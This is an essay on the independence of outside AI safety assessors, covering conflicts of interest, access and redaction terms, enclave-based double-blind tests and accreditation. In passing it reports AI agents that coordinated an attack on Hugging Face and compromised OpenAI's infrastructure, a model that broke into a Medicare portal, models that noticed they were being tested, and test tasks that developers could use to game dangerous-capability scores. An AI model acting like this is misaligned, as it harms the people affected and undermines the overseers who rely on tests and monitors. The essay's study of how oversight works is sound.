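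*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found the opposite pattern among 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts from 1990 to 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the commission had, on the whole, enforced the law harder, by measures such as the share of losses recovered and whether the case named the chief executive. Talent could explain part of this, since a gifted lawyer gets better results and better job offers. The same problem affected the finding that states whose bank examiners often left for jobs in finance were tougher on banks. Still, both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the revolving door always makes overseers lenient.

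The two studies differ in who was hiring. Let $J$ be how much more a job at the audited company is worth to the auditor than the next best job, and $b$ the amount by which an adverse report lowers the chance of getting it. Let $R$ be the value of a reputation for finding problems, and $h$ the chance that other employers can tell the work was good. An auditor who thinks only of their career will be strict when

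$$hR > bJ.$$

Government lawyers argued in public, so $h$ was high. The law firms weren't the defendants and could sell the lawyers' expertise to clients, so $b$ was close to zero. Analysts who wanted to join a company they rated risked annoying it. Outsiders could see the rating but little of the reasoning behind it, which made good work harder to recognise.

An AI assessor could be in either position. Suppose a job at the developer is worth $2 million more over several years than any alternative, and an adverse report makes an offer 10 percentage points less likely. The report then costs the assessor $200,000 on average. Suppose also that a reputation for rigour is worth $500,000, but other employers have only a 30 percent chance of recognising good work. Strictness then earns the assessor $150,000 on average, which is less than the report costs. If publishing the methods and data raised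 that chance to 60 percent, strictness would earn $300,000, which is more than the report costs.

Developers also hire safety researchers for their skill at finding faults in models, so an assessor who discovers an ingenious attack may improve their chances of a job. Discovering that managers ignored their own safety framework is less likely to help. Buyers should therefore worry more about career incentives in an audit of a company's conduct than in a technical test.

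### What 17,000 factory audits found

Many clothing and electronics brands use private auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories obey rules on safety, wages and child labour. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits across 66 countries. They found that auditors reported fewer violations when:

- a member of the team had audited the factory before;
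- the team had less training or less experience;
- all the auditors were men;
- the supplier paid for the audit.

The last result agrees with the evidence on auditee-pays arrangements, and the first is what Kwak's relationship mechanism would predict. A factory might also have fixed what the auditor found last time, though the researchers controlled for its number of previous audits. A returning auditor may also stop seeing things a newcomer would notice, even without any loyalty to the managers.

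Unlike in the Gujarat experiment, nobody repeated the audits in this study to find the true number of violations, so a team that reported more might have been more thorough or just fussier. But more training is unlikely to make auditors invent violations, so the result on training probably reflects better detection. The researchers also didn't assign the auditors at random.

For AI, the findings support changing some of an assessor's staff between visits and forming teams whose members notice different things. The result on all-male teams doesn't establish that every kind of variety helps, so it is weak evidence that adding an economist to a team of machine learning researchers would uncover more problems. There may be other good reasons to add one.

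### Moves between developers, donors and assessors

Most people who can assess a frontier model learned how at a developer, at another assessor or with money from the same few donors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces such links among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors and research groups. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at a philanthropic organisation and now heads Guidelight, a member of the forum. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce and co-founded a company that insures AI agents. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, previously led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, according to MINT.

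Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the inspectors were their former staff, funded by their investors' charities. That's a fair question about public trust, but his evidence shows only who is connected to whom, and he says his point isn't about individual actions. Former employees also know where a developer keeps its unflattering records, and some left because they disagreed with how it handled safety.

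Shares create a more definite conflict than past employment. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time. Suppose a former employee now works for an assessor and still holds $3 million of the developer's shares. If a bad report lowered the share price by 5 percent, that person would lose $150,000, which may be a large part of a year's salary at a nonprofit.

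A stock market listing worsens this conflict. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR released an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, while the company was preparing what could be the largest listing ever. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding could alarm people who fear the technology and please prospective shareholders, so even if readers knew an assessor had a conflict of interest, they couldn't tell which way it was likely to bias the assessment.

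Goodfire may have conflicts of interest that favor OpenAI and others that work against it. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, one of OpenAI's assessors partly belongs to a company that could benefit from OpenAI's embarrassment. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

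An assessor's donors can also hold shares in AI companies, an issue in the dispute over Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic stake. Bak-Coleman complains that the forum's standard lets such stakes go undisclosed.

### The complaint that assessors are hostile to the industry

Some American officials have worried about the opposite bias. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the Trump administration distrusted many assessors because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good. Many members fear that AI could cause human extinction and want to slow its development. These ties had threatened to make outside assessment unacceptable to the White House, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, dismissed such assessments as "pseudoscience". The administration changed its position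 with the White House Accord.

The complaint has some merit. By Kwak's reasoning, people who share an outlook will trust each other's claims more readily, whether they belong to an industry or criticize it. An assessor that depends on donations also has a financial reason to exaggerate danger, because worried donors give more.

But a shared outlook among assessors doesn't show that their results are wrong. In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. An organisation determined to make AI look powerful would have had good reason to withhold the result. One study can't settle whether assessors' outlook biases their work, but a sceptic could collect an assessor's predictions over several years and count how often it overestimated the danger.

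An assessor who fears the dangers of AI may find Anthropic's staff more congenial than those of other developers, because Anthropic presents itself as the developer most concerned about the same dangers. When METR published its November assessment, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. METR and McCandlish may both have been right, but their agreement would be more convincing if someone with a different outlook checked the conclusions.

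To counter assessors' shared outlook, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks developers to admit several organisations with different viewpoints and to let them report where their conclusions differ. METR's assessment did mention disagreement within its own team. The proposal is sensible, but under the letter's terms the developer still chooses the organisations. Bak-Coleman also finds that many of the forum's members developed with funding from effective altruist donors, with exceptions such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Several assessors with the same donors and former employers may provide little more variety of viewpoint than one.

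The complaint about auditors' shared outlook matters less for measurements than for judgements. An assessor who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction and one who finds the idea absurd should get the same figure for how often a model completes a hacking task, and a back-check can show if they don't. They may well disagree about whether that figure makes the model too dangerous to release. An assessor could therefore publish the measurement separately and let people with different views interpret it.

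### What each remedy costs when experts are few

The forum's 19-page standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, relies mainly on disclosure. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard bars a company from having organisational or financial control over the assessor evaluating its system, and requires the assessor to disclose potential conflicts. A checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for that company or a direct competitor. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the forum's chair is Conrad Stosz of Transluce, so assessors are largely writing the rules on their own conflicts of interest.

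Bak-Coleman's main criticism is that the employment question covers only the present. He gives three examples:

- One person who worked on METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o, the model whose official safety document lists him as a contributor.
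- A former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his old job.

None of this is evidence of a skewed result. In the first case, Bak-Coleman's source is METR's published disclosures, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. METR also has a broader test, based on whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. The test is better than the checklist because it covers conflicts that nobody thought to list, but METR applies it to itself. The forum could easily close the gap in the checklist by asking about job talks and recent employers. The scientific journal PNAS, for instance, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

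Disclosing a conflict of interest is easy, but it can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes experiments in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave more biased advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. An insurer's specialists should be better at discounting biased advice than these volunteers were, but only if they can judge how much a conflict matters.

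California's AB 1405, the law on the register of auditors, goes beyond disclosure and imposes a 12-month bar on moves between auditing a company and working for it. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods in both directions. Barring auditors from later jobs with the developer lowers $J$, because they have to wait a year for its salary. But the developer could still offer a job that starts after the bar ends, so the rule should also cover job talks. A bar on auditing a recent employer reduces the effect of old loyalties, but it also excludes people who know the developer's current systems.

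Suppose 20 people outside the AI developers can test whether a model deceives its maker. Four left the audited developer within the past year, and another six left in the three years before that. A 12-month bar on auditing a former employer leaves 16 people, and a 48-month bar leaves 10. If half of those 10 own shares in some AI developer, a ban on all such shares leaves five, who may all be on one team. The ban would exclude fewer people if it covered only shares in the audited company and its direct competitors, and if people had time to sell.

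| Remedy | What it does | Cost when experts are few | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, as in AEF-1 | Lets readers discount a conflict | Almost nothing | The conflict itself remains |
| 12-month bar, as in AB 1405 | Delays the reward of a job, or weakens old ties | Fewer people can work on each audit | Promises of a later job, unless the bar covers them |
| Selling shares | Removes the direct financial stake | Tax bills, and some people will refuse | Friendships, outlook and relatives' shares |
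| Mixed teams | Add people with other backgrounds | Extra staff who need time to learn | Any view that the whole team shares |
| Rotation | Interrupts relationships | Each new person has to learn the systems | Hopes of a job, and shares |

Auditors can't always sell their shares in a developer while it is privately owned, and an early employee who sells may owe tax on nearly the whole value of the shares. American federal officials who have to sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the capital gains tax. A legislature could give registered AI auditors the same relief, which would cost the government some revenue but wouldn't shrink the pool of experts. Auditors who can't yet sell should stay off audits of the developer whose shares they hold.

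A partial exclusion wastes less expertise. When American cardiologists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a company that makes an affected or competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the related recommendations. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could explain OpenAI's systems to an audit team while others wrote the conclusions. The engineer could still influence colleagues, so partial exclusion works best for recent employment and small conflicts, and would be a poor safeguard for someone with millions of dollars in shares.

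Rotating staff is hard for small assessors. If METR replaced all six people at Anthropic every year and never sent anyone back, this posting would use 18 people in three years, more than a third of its full-time staff. It could instead replace two of the six each year, so that most of the team would still know Anthropic's systems. Koivula and Tlaie propose periodically replacing the assessor itself, as Britain requires listed companies to do with their auditors. Few assessors cover each kind of risk, so a developer might have to replace a specialist with an assessor that has little experience of that risk.

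Another option, which doesn't restrict anyone's career, is to review employees' recent work when they leave for a company they assessed. American law has required this of rating agencies since 2010, and requires them to revise a rating if a conflict of interest influenced it. An AI assessor could commit to the same review, using people who hadn't worked on the original report. The review would come too late to stop the release of a dangerous model, but it would make staff less confident that a favour to a future employer would go unnoticed.

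## Setting the scope, access and publication rights of an audit

An assessor that takes no fee, owns no shares and wants no job at the developer still depends on it to be invited back. A developer that dislikes a report can offer fewer days of access and older models next time, without making any threat. It can also steer the current audit by choosing which questions the assessor examines, which records it sees and which people it meets.

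### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows both kinds of influence. On 28 July 2026, METR published a list of questions that a thorough external investigation of such an incident should answer. The next evening, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, arrived at OpenAI for a visit planned to last two days.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The scope was limited to seven questions and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation and planned fixes. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved,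 which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either.

The three investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They couldn't read all of this in a few days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered often unreliable. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as later saying that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, so they were short of time rather than computing power.

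OpenAI improved the terms as the work went on. After the investigators questioned in their first report how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back for two days. After they noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, it invited them again and supplied a fuller set. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI was determined to hide the scale of the attack. The published findings were also unflattering to the company. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

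OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. The private version contained over 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented on the draft. In return, they could describe the general terms of their visit and state on the first page that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

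Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders into the next investigation, and acknowledged that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

Few auditors in any industry admit this, and METR deserves credit for doing so. Its motive was also partly public-spirited, since an investigation that frightens every other developer into secrecy could do more harm than good. The footnote gives no sign that OpenAI asked for gentler treatment, so it doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. But a reader can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR had had a legal right to return.

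### What each level of access can prove

The four AI Assurance Levels, which Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, grade an audit by how much it could prove even if the company were less than honest:

1. **Level 1:** Auditors can say whether the evidence supports the company's claims about one system, but most of that evidence comes from the company.
2. **Level 2:** Auditors can compare some of the company's statements with its internal records and practices, but still have to trust it on much of the rest.
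3. **Level 3:** Auditors would depend on the company's word less than at level 2, though they still couldn't rule out a significant deception.
4. **Level 4:** Auditors would verify the company's claims continuously and could rule out significant deception.

Suppose a developer reports that its model lets staff shut it down in 99 percent of tests. An auditor at level 1 might rerun the tests on a model the developer provides and get the same figure. But the developer could have trained the model to do well on exactly those tests, in which case the figure would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies whether models resist shutdown, has argued that outsiders need the training data to find out, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. An auditor at level 2 might see those data. At level 3 the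 auditor might take them directly from the developer's systems instead of accepting a copy, and at level 4 the auditor would also watch for changes after the test.

By these definitions the Hugging Face investigation was at level 1. It concerned one incident, and the investigators worked from data that OpenAI had selected and later expanded.

### Who approved earlier reports

Developers used to have even more control over what outsiders could publish. In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it made the final decision on which outside findings to include in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

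That year OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. Beforehand, it ran experiments to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Repeating the experiments would have taken too many resources, so OpenAI asked outside experts, including METR, to review its methods and results instead. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reported in the models' system card that it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent. A review like this can catch a badly designed experiment, but it can't show whether the company reported the results truthfully. METR published its own summary on 23 October 2025, about 11 weeks after the release, by which time people had downloaded the models and OpenAI couldn't recall them.

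METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies rather than single models. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

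If a company can approve which non-public facts an assessor publishes, the report can be misleading even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose an assessor learns ten such facts about the company's safeguards, five reassuring and five worrying. If the company approves all the reassuring ones and two of the worrying ones, five of the seven published facts are reassuring, compared with five of the ten the assessor knows. The assessor can correct for this in its overall judgement, but readers can't check whether the correction is right without seeing the withheld facts.

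METR (2026) opened its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on its independence, disclosing that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. A lawyer might have good reason to remove a trade secret, but approval by communications staff is more worrying because they are responsible for the company's image.

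In the pilot that METR and Redwood ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, two researchers tested the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary ten weeks later. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but they hadn't verified this.

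A pilot that examines weaknesses in a security system needs more secrecy than most audits, because publishing the details could help an attacker. The public could still have learned how much OpenAI had removed. In March 2026 Anthropic had shown METR its full report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) then published an assessment of the redactions, which covered their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. Readers still couldn't see the missing passages, but an outside reviewer had read them and could object to their removal.

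An assessor can also refuse to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo had noticed the model often remarking that it was being tested. Apollo thought it would learn little about the model's real behaviour without substantial further experiments, and there was no time to run them before the release. A developer that allows too little time can end up with a weak report or none, and publishing the refusal lets outsiders see this.

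### From the September pledges to the November agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic pledged to do so. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would match the pledge with "employee-like access". Both companies were under pressure after the summer's incidents, and neither had yet settled what "employee-like access" meant.

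Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded assessor later that month. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that such access would let assessors watch models develop during training, speak directly to employees and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the four areas for testing and seven principles that OpenAI published for assessors. The principles include giving the developer time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. This is normal in software security. Google's Project Zero, for example, generally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The delay needs a fixed end, or a developer can postpone an embarrassing report by never finishing the repair.

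METR's six-person team started work at Anthropic in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the team's access as similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except that METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what they cover. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

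These terms followed hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outsiders could publish, though a person familiar with the talks told the agency that Anthropic had recently become more open.

METR is so far the only assessor with this much access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of assessors, and those in the lowest do narrow reviews and need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. This puts SecureBio in an awkward position, since the company it is reviewing will decide whether to promote it. Anthropic could avoid the problem by publishing in advance what an assessor has to do to move up a tier.

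OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Zvi's blog post quotes at length from that announcement and Apollo's. The table compares the agreements' terms with those at Anthropic, using these quotations, Transluce's announcement and press reports.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time | What it may see | Whom it may speak to | Who may redact | What it publishes |
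|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints (saved versions), relevant data, monitoring records | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | OpenAI, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, including questions it couldn't assess |
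| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No dates in the terms Zvi quotes | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | None mentioned in the terms Zvi quotes | OpenAI, for confidential information | Its findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, then about eight more in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved | OpenAI, for confidential information | Its findings, except results on models used only internally |
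| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | No dates in the terms Zvi quotes | Internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | OpenAI, for confidential information | Some findings as the work progresses |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | No end date in NDTV's report | Most of what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Employees generally | Anthropic, in narrow categories; METR can object publicly | Its own assessments, without approval |
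| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | A single review | Limited information | No terms in NDTV's report | Anthropic | Only what Anthropic approves |

The reinforcement learning listed in METR's row is training in which a model tries a task repeatedly and developers reward the attempts that succeed. METR can set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected, but it can't examine the rest of the company's training on its own initiative. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. According to Zvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. A second METR project, on monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

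The exception for Transluce matters because some of the worst behaviour of 2026 came from models that OpenAI never meant to release, including the one that broke into the Australian Medicare portal. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a similar tendency in an internal model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

### Approved interviewees and three dismissed researchers

Critics quickly pointed out that this was much less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive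 conversation with them.

This last rule could matter a lot if, for example, eight of a developer's 400 technical staff know about an incident that the company hasn't reported.

| How the assessor meets staff | Chance that it hears about the incident from at least one person |
|---|---|
| It interviews 20 people chosen at random, and they answer honestly | 34% |
| Anyone may approach it privately, and each of the eight has a one-in-four chance of doing so | 90% |
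| Anyone may approach it but the company will know, and the chance falls to one in fifty | 15% |
| It interviews 20 people chosen by the company | Whatever the company wants it to be |

An assessor can learn about a problem even if most of the employees who know about it stay silent, as long as a few can speak without their employer finding out. Private access to staff would therefore help the assessor more than a long list of interviews approved by the employer.

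Apollo's agreement also limits how it can use anything it hears. If an employee says that a model tried to get round a safeguard, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has a fair purpose, because one employee's recollection can be wrong, and the right to report a refusal is useful. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns that somebody talked, and with a short list of approved employees it may not be hard to guess who.

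Before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact. According to Zvi, they were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but points out that they could discourage other staff from helping assessors.

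All three dismissed employees said that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni wrote that, in the week he left, outside assessors were bargaining with the company over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed to employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". They may resent their former employer, so their account of its motives deserves some caution, but their description of the terms matches what the assessors announced.

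OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people who weren't on the approved list and could seek official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which is less demanding than Altman's pledge.

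Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let OpenAI have the final say on much of what assessors examine, or set different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support its criticism. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI promised not to withhold anything merely because it could look bad. Apollo will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI is keeping that promise, because a company can also describe most unflattering records as confidential.

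Apollo openly calls the pilot a first step. It wants the same access as an employee, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide. It also considers its right to describe the terms publicly essential to the agreement. In some respects the agreement is already better than the one METR accepted at OpenAI that summer. Apollo's team will have four months instead of six days, and OpenAI can no longer redact whatever it likes.

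The four assessments cover models, tests and monitoring, but as Zvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is their largest gap. If OpenAI broke its own safety framework, which California law now penalises, its assessors could do everything they had agreed to do without noticing. METR's work at Anthropic does cover the company's practices, and is closer to level 2.

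Anthropic compares that arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But the law requires those examiners to be there, and a bank can't ask them to leave after a bad report, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. METR has used its freedom to publish so far, releasing reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, as well as its November assessment. A finding that stops Anthropic from launching a product will be a harder test of that freedom.

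### Keeping secrets on both sides

Developers have reasons to restrict access. Some worry that assessors' staff could take valuable information to a rival, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An assessor is also another target for hackers. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

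Assessors also need to keep their test tasks secret from developers. Suppose a model can complete 30 percent of the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities, and the developer has promised extra safeguards above 25 percent. If the developer has seen 40 percent of the tasks and trained the model to fail them, the model completes only 30 percent of the other 60 percent, so its score falls to 18 percent. The developer then avoids the safeguards although the model is as dangerous as before. This could also happen by accident if the developer unknowingly included the tasks in the data it uses to train models to refuse harmful requests.

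Google and AVERI, the auditing organisation that Miles Brundage leads, have tried a double-blind test of an AI model, which is meant to protect both sides. In such a test, the developer doesn't see the assessor's questions, and the assessor doesn't see the model's weights or design.

One way to arrange this is with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that processes data while keeping it encrypted to everyone else. The enclave can also prove to both sides which program it ran.

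1. The developer and the assessor agree on the program that will run the test, and on what it will reveal.
2. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model. The assessor does the same for the questions.
3. Both load their material into the enclave, which checks the fingerprints.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as the share of tasks completed.

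The fingerprints stop the developer from substituting a safer model and the assessor from changing the questions after seeing the score. The developer can also use the model's fingerprint to show that the model it released is the one the assessor tested. Fingerprints would have been useful for FrontierMath, where OpenAI had access to many of the problems Epoch used to test OpenAI's models.

The method suits tests with fixed questions and answers that a program can score. It works less well when the assessor needs to read a model's reasoning or change the questions in response to an answer, because each exchange reveals more to one side. It doesn't help with an audit of conduct, because an assessor can't interview an engineer inside an enclave or learn from a score whether managers ignored a warning. A double-blind test could therefore remove one excuse for refusing access to a model, but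 developers would still have to open their records and let their staff talk to assessors.

### The clauses to look for

A board or regulator can write these terms into an agreement. An insurer or journalist who sees only the final report can look for the warning signs.

| Clause | What it should provide | Warning sign when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The assessor can add questions and follow evidence beyond the agreed dates or models | The report leaves out events that are obviously connected to its subject |
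| Conduct | The assessor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework | The report describes models in detail and says nothing about managers' decisions |
| Records | The assessor draws its own samples from the original records | The developer prepared the data, and nobody checked what was missing |
| Time | The assessor can extend the visit if it can't finish | Unchecked AI summaries support important conclusions |
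| Staff | Any employee can speak to the assessor privately without punishment | The developer chose the interviewees or has to know who made contact |
| Team | The developer can object to an individual assessor only for stated reasons | The developer approves every member of the team |
| Redactions | A short, closed list of reasons, which excludes embarrassment | The developer can remove "any non-public information", or its communications staff approve the text |
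| Disputes | The assessor can say where the developer removed something and whether it mattered | The report has no statement about redactions |
| Publication | A fixed deadline, with a limited delay for repairs | Months pass between the visit and the report without an explanation |
| Renewal | Both sides agree the next visit before the first report, and the assessor can announce an early end | A regular series of reports stops and nobody says why |

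The renewal clause most directly addresses the pressure that Wijk and colleagues described. A developer that has committed to three annual visits would have to publicly break a contract to cancel the second because it disliked the first. It could still make the later visits unpleasant by interpreting the other clauses as narrowly as possible.

If a developer refuses most of this list, the assessor should insist on the right to describe the audit's terms and the developer's refusals and redactions without approval. Readers can then see which of the other clauses are missing and judge how much the report is worth, although the assessor gains no further access. If the developer refuses this right too, the assessor should publicly decline the work before signing any agreement that would prevent it from disclosing the refusal.

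## Licensing and inspecting the auditors

An assessor with good access, freedom to publish and no financial tie to the developer can still do careless work, and readers of its report can't tell whether it studied the developer's records or skimmed them. Accreditation is supposed to solve this by restricting the work to bodies that an authority has judged competent and independent. But the authority usually makes that judgement at the start, and an auditor can later grow careless or friendly with the developer. Experience in accounting, medical devices and banking shows that much depends on what the authority does after its initial judgement.

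### The board that inspects accounting firms

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely reviewed one another. Each firm had a reason to be lenient, since it could expect a rival to review it in turn. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, its auditor Arthur Andersen announced that Deloitte, a competitor, had given Andersen's audit practice a clean report.

Later in 2002, Congress replaced these reviews with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States. Every year, the board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors pick a sample of audits, mostly riskier ones, read the working papers and question the firm's staff. They mainly check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its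 opinion.

Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but they can't choose the board that oversees those auditors. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee based on each company's market value, so companies can't lower the fee by changing auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the five board members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves the board's budget. The board can fine a firm, bar individuals from the profession or cancel a firm's registration, which stops the firm from auditing listed companies.

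The public part of each inspection report describes faulty audits without naming the clients. Criticism of the firm's general quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but a company choosing an auditor may never learn which firms had the worst controls.

### Whether inspections improved audits

The best evidence that inspection improves audits comes from auditors outside the United States. Foreign firms that audit companies listed in New York have to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but for years some governments, including China's, didn't let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. Once inspections began, the auditors it could inspect issued more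 warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed less sign of manipulating profits. The two groups hadn't differed in this way before, so the prospect of inspection probably caused much of the improvement.

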